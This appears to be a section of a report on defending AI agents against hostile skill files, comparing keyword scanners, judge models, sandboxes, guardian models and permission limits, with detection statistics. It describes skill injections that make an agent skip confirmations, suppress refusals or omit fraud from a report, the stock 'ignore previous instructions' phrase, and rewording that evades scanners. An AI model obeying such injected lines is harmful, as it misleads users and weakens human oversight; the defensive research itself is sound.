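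SkillSafetyBench has its clearest example of a targeted safety behaviour in reporting. The user asks the agent to flag suspicious invoices. According to the skill and an accompanying note, the bank details on certain invoices don't match because the supplier changed banks, and somebody has already cleared them. An agent that believes this leaves those invoices out and delivers an otherwise normal report. The skill gives the agent a reason to think there is no fraud to report without ever telling it to stop reporting fraud, so a search for phrases that forbid warnings or reports would miss it.

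## Screening skills and limiting what they can change

After a skill is published, a registry can search its text for suspicious phrases, have a judge model read it, or run it in a sandbox. Whoever runs the agent can use another model to filter the skill as it loads, and set software limits on what the agent can do. Developers built most of these defences against theft and malware, and several can't detect a line whose only effect is to stop the model from asking, warning or refusing.

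### Keyword rules

The simplest check is to search for fixed phrases, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, measured how well such searches find lines that loosen human oversight, for example by telling the agent to act without approval, skip a safeguard or leave something out of its report. Their categories cover confirmation and disclosure but not refusal.

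They ran two open-source scanners, one from Cisco and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on 400 hand-labelled lines, 61 of which loosened oversight. Both can run on rules alone or with a language model added.

| Method | Loosening lines caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 2% | 14% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 21% | 21% |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 15% | 39% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 46% | 27% |
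| GPT-5.4 asked about oversight | 61% | 71% |

In a larger sample, the only lines loosening safety behaviours that Cisco's rules caught were orders to ignore previous instructions. Neither scanner's rules caught any instructions to keep going without stopping. About 29% of the rules' flags were for lines requiring more oversight. One SkillSpector rule flags both "do not auto-approve" and the opposite instruction.

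All 400 lines used common wording about oversight. Sanko and Tian estimate, with a wide margin of error, that only about a third of loosening lines do, so scanners might do even worse on the rest.

A stock phrase can also get a harmless skill flagged. ClawHub's *Training Manager* (2026) is the registry's scan page for a skill that helps users train an OpenClaw agent by editing its rule and memory files. The model's review rated the skill benign, but human review was still compulsory solely because the scan had found a phrase about ignoring previous instructions. The match may have come from the skill's own checks for prompt injection, since a check for a phrase normally has to contain it. A more useful finding in the same review was that the skill saves behavioural rules that affect the agent in later sessions.

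### Judge models

A judge model can recognise an instruction even when its wording is unfamiliar. *SkillVetBench* (2026) includes 19 skills with prompt injections. VirusTotal flagged none and ClawScan, ClawHub's own review, flagged three, while a judge model flagged all 19. The judge also cleared all 22 harmless skills in the test, although that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%. Opus 4.5 also rejected most injected skills when Schmotz and colleagues asked it to judge them.

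Results depend heavily on how developers set up the judge. In *AgentTrap* (2026), three scanners that use judge models flagged 44, 50 and 80 of the same 91 malicious skills. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) compared methods by F1, a score that combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of flags that are correct. Fixed rules scored 0.26. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.47 on its own and 0.68 when it also received a structured list of the ways each skill departed from its description. Such a list may be less helpful for detecting a skill that bans refusals, because a ban needs no code or permissions.

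The results also depend on what the model is asked. The last three rows of the table above use the same model. The scanners use it to check whether a skill is malicious, and a line that lets a job run uninterrupted usually isn't. Sanko and Tian asked it whether the line gives people more or less control over the agent, and it found more of the lines that loosen control, with far fewer mistakes. A registry looking for lines that forbid the model to refuse would presumably have to ask about those as well.

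A judge also has to distinguish text that undermines safety from text that only discusses it. ClawHub's *test-skill* generates tests of whether a model can be tricked into giving forbidden information, and its examples show the model refusing. ClawHub nevertheless flagged it as suspicious. The pattern scanner had nothing to analyse because the skill contains no code. The written review described the skill as plausible for safety testing but criticised it for having the agent collect and write harmful prompts and for not declaring where it stores them. Those concerns are fair, but they don't include weakening refusals, and a user who sees only the label can't tell that. The skill with five overrides that Liu and colleagues found presents the opposite difficulty, because its author advertised it as a safety tool.

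Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, report that the ClawHub registry's review marked 37.8% of 67,453 skills as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should check the skill before trusting it, perhaps because it asks for broad access or is poorly explained. The review uses three scanners. VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files, a static scanner looks for risky patterns in code and text, and SkillSpector assesses the instructions and declared capabilities. Just one of the three scanners flagged the skill in 82% of flagged cases, and none of them fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill. *Context Matters* (2026) found similarly little agreement among five scanners, which all flagged the same skill in only 33 cases.

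People find problems that all of ClawHub's scanners miss. Xiong and Zhang had two annotators judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the annotators thought needed review, VirusTotal 25% and the static scanner 22%. The annotators would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox test checks what the agent does with a skill, so disguised wording matters less. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) describes SkillDetonate, which has an agent run each skill in an isolated container. When the agent tries to read a sensitive file, such as one containing passwords, SkillDetonate gives it a labelled marker instead of the contents, then tracks the marker through other files, programs and the agent's text. A skill fails if marked data goes to an unapproved outside address, or if the skill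 causes the agent to write outside approved folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

SkillDetonate detected 97% of the attacks in a benchmark and 87% of real malicious skills, and it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. However, the researchers chose attacks that leave evidence a sandbox can record. They left social-engineering attacks out of the benchmark. They also excluded 81 of the 703 real malicious skills, whose effects they couldn't reproduce in the test container.

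Neither detection rate applies to suppressed refusals. Nobody makes a harmful request in the sandbox, so the agent has nothing to refuse, and a harmful answer wouldn't break either rule. Suppressed confirmations are almost as hard to detect, because the log records a deletion but not whether the agent would otherwise have asked. The rule on writing could catch a skill that saves an instruction in the agent's memory or rule files, but not if the tester has approved changes to those files, which anyone testing the training skill would have to do.

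Even for the harms it covers, SkillDetonate missed some skills, mostly because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. A registry could also test whether the agent still refuses harmful requests with a skill loaded, but running hundreds of requests would take far longer than the two and a half minutes SkillDetonate takes per skill.

Attackers can also evade scanners. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports a test in which researchers disguised malicious skills, and the best static scanner's detection rate fell from about 99% to roughly 10%.

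### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed instruction overrides in 24 of 98,380 skills, which is also about 24 per 100,000. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of skills with an override and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 skills, it would find 23 of the 24 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be

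$$\frac{0.95p}{0.95p + 0.01(1-p)} \approx 2.3\%$$

where $p = 24/98{,}380$ is the share of skills with an override.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner flagged 55% of 60 harmless skills, and 67% with a small language model added. A set of YARA rules, a common format for malware patterns, flagged 82%. At 55%, a search of 100,000 skills would produce about 55,000 false alarms. These 60 skills may not be typical of a registry, but Liu and colleagues also found that, in practice, at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best scanner they tried that didn't run the skills were malicious in any way.

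Because the figure of 24 is probably an undercount, the table repeats the calculation with higher numbers, keeping the 95% and the 1%.

| Skills with the text, per 100,000 | Basis | True finds | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Confirmed overrides | 23 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 240 | Ten times as many | 228 | 998 | 19% |
| 4,358 | Every skill the initial scan flagged | 4,140 | 956 | 81% |
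| 5,800 | Skills with a line that loosens oversight | 5,510 | 942 | 85% |

Precision passes 50% once about one skill in 100 contains the text. Undercounting can also make a scanner look worse than it is, because a tester who relies on the confirmed list will count real but unconfirmed overrides as false alarms.

The last row comes from Sanko and Tian, who used a trained classifier to search 1.53 million English skills and found lines that loosen safety behaviours in 5.8% of them, or about 88,000. Most of these lines are conveniences, such as a setting that lets an installer run without prompts, and the researchers see no sign of intent to harm. A broad search can therefore find many examples even though such lines are rare, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

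A precision of 2% is far too low for blocking skills automatically or for warning users, who would soon learn to ignore the warnings. It is more tolerable in a first filter for human reviewers, who would read about 1,000 skills instead of 100,000. At ten minutes each, reading 1,000 skills would take roughly 170 hours.

### A guardian model between the agent and its skills

Whoever runs the agent can also screen a skill when the agent loads it. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a study by Patronus AI and NVIDIA, tested a second model, called a guardian, that handles skills for the agent. In the filtering version, the agent asks the guardian for a skill's instructions during the session and receives a cleaned version. In the rewriting version, the guardian edits all the skills before the session starts. The guardian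 used the same model as the agent but didn't know the user's task.

The researchers combined 48 injections from SKILL-INJECT with ordinary tasks to make 139 tests. They measured task completion on the 100 tests where a successful attack wouldn't destroy the finished work.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded: no guardian | Filtering | Rewriting | Tasks completed: no guardian | Filtering | Rewriting |
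|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 12.9% | 7.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

Both versions of the guardian cut successful attacks by well over half for every model. Sonnet completed slightly more tasks with a guardian, while the other two models completed 4 to 7 points fewer, but these differences are small enough to be chance. It is less clear which version works better for Sonnet, because the paper's detailed breakdown lists ten successful attacks (7.2%) under filtering, while its main results give that rate for rewriting.

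Instructions to the agent helped less than a guardian did. A general security policy of 48 rules reduced attacks on Sonnet from 36.0% to 26.6%, and a warning that named the exact attack reduced them to 23.0%. Fujinuma and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because a guardian can remove the hostile line before the agent reads it, whereas an agent with a policy must resist the line while working.

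Rewriting can damage a skill. The guardian deleted every supporting document and tried to merge their contents into the main file. PowerPoint skills lost 58% of their text and Word skills 52%, and about half of the rewritten skills still referred to the deleted documents. Even so, 17.6% of the injections survived, mostly because they resembled ordinary working instructions, such as a backup step. Filtering was weakest when the agent asked for all of a skill's documentation at once, and when the skill was short, so the injection made up more of the text.

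The researchers then reworded the injections by translating whole skills into Spanish and Japanese, and by using a program to search for other ways to present the same instruction as a normal part of a skill. They tested these versions with Sonnet on 43 combinations of injection and task, chosen because the wordings from the search had worked well on them.

| Wording | No guardian | Filtering | Rewriting |
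|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 55.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| At least one of all the wordings | 81.4% | 18.6% | 39.5% |

Filtering held up much better than rewriting, although its failures doubled from four combinations to eight. It also reduced task completion more than in the main test. With the original wording, the agent completed 39.5% of the tasks under filtering and 58.1% without a guardian. The search looked for wordings that worked on an unguarded agent, so an attacker who tested against the guardian might find more effective ones.

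None of the 48 injections concerns refusal. The closest tell the agent to skip a security check or a payment verification. A guardian might well remove a ban on refusals from a PDF skill, where it has no ordinary use. It would have more trouble with an instruction not to ask questions, because some users want that and the guardian has no information about what this user is doing. The study also assumes an innocent user, but someone who installs a skill to get fewer refusals can leave the guardian out.

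### Limits enforced in software

Some protections don't depend on any model's judgement when the agent acts. The oldest is least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs. Under *SkillGuard* (2026), each skill lists its permissions, and software checks them each time the agent tries to use the skill. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a sandbox in which a skill can't reach anything it hasn't declared. With either system, a PDF skill that declares only access to documents can't upload them, even if its body contains instructions to do so.

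A skill's author can declare more access than the skill needs, and some skills legitimately need broad access. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore limits each action to what the user's current task requires. This limit is tighter than a fixed list, but working out what the task requires takes some of the judgement that a fixed list avoids.

Software can also enforce confirmations. Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that the harness enforces from those that exist only as instructions. A skill can remove an instructed checkpoint with one sentence. It can also bypass an enforced one by telling the agent to run a command with an option that suppresses prompts, and such options account for about a third of the loosening lines Sanko and Tian labelled. A harness that protects files should therefore ask for confirmation before any deletion, regardless of the options in the command, though this only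 helps if the user reads the question before approving it.

Pinned versions stop an author from changing a skill after someone has approved it. *Cloak and Detonate* suggests recording a fingerprint of the skill's files during the scan and checking it before each run, which would break skills that update themselves. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClosureBound, a system that ties each permission to the exact version of a skill and of everything it depends on. Pinning also preserves any hostile line that the reviewer missed.

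Registries can also set rules about what they will distribute. Koc and colleagues describe a browser skill that ClawHub's review marked as malicious because it openly promotes getting past bot checks. They argue that a registry can reasonably refuse such a skill even if it doesn't harm the person who installs it. The same argument would cover skills advertised as removing a model's safety behaviours, though someone would still have to recognise them. Cryptographic signing, which would let users confirm that a skill is the one the registry reviewed, was only a proposal at ClawHub when they wrote.

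For the milder lines, Sanko and Tian recommend that skill authors state when each instruction applies, such as only during automated tests. About 70% of the loosening lines have no such limit. Fixing these lines at the source looks feasible because people copy skills so often that 960 distinct lines account for half of all occurrences.

These measures can replace some safety behaviours better than others.

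| Safety behaviour | What software can do | What still needs a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for confirmation | Hold the action until the user approves | Noticing that an ordinary action is unwise this time |
| Refusing to take an action | Block the tool, file or address | Noticing misuse of access the task needs |
| Disclosing actions | Show the user a log | Explaining what the actions mean |
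| Disclosing AI involvement | Add a fixed label to documents | Judging where a label is required |
| Warning and reporting | Show a general notice | Finding the specific problem |
| Declining to write harmful text | Very little | Judging the request and the answer |

An agent that has no network access and must ask for confirmation before every deletion can still write a convincing fraudulent email. The model writes text in every task, so a skill can't be denied that ability by withholding a permission. Banning certain words would block legitimate work on the same subjects and miss harmful text that avoids them. Some providers run classifiers that can block a harmful answer even after a skill has changed the model's behaviour. But a classifier is usually another model making a judgement, so it can be wrong, and people who run an open model on their own computer can choose not to use one.
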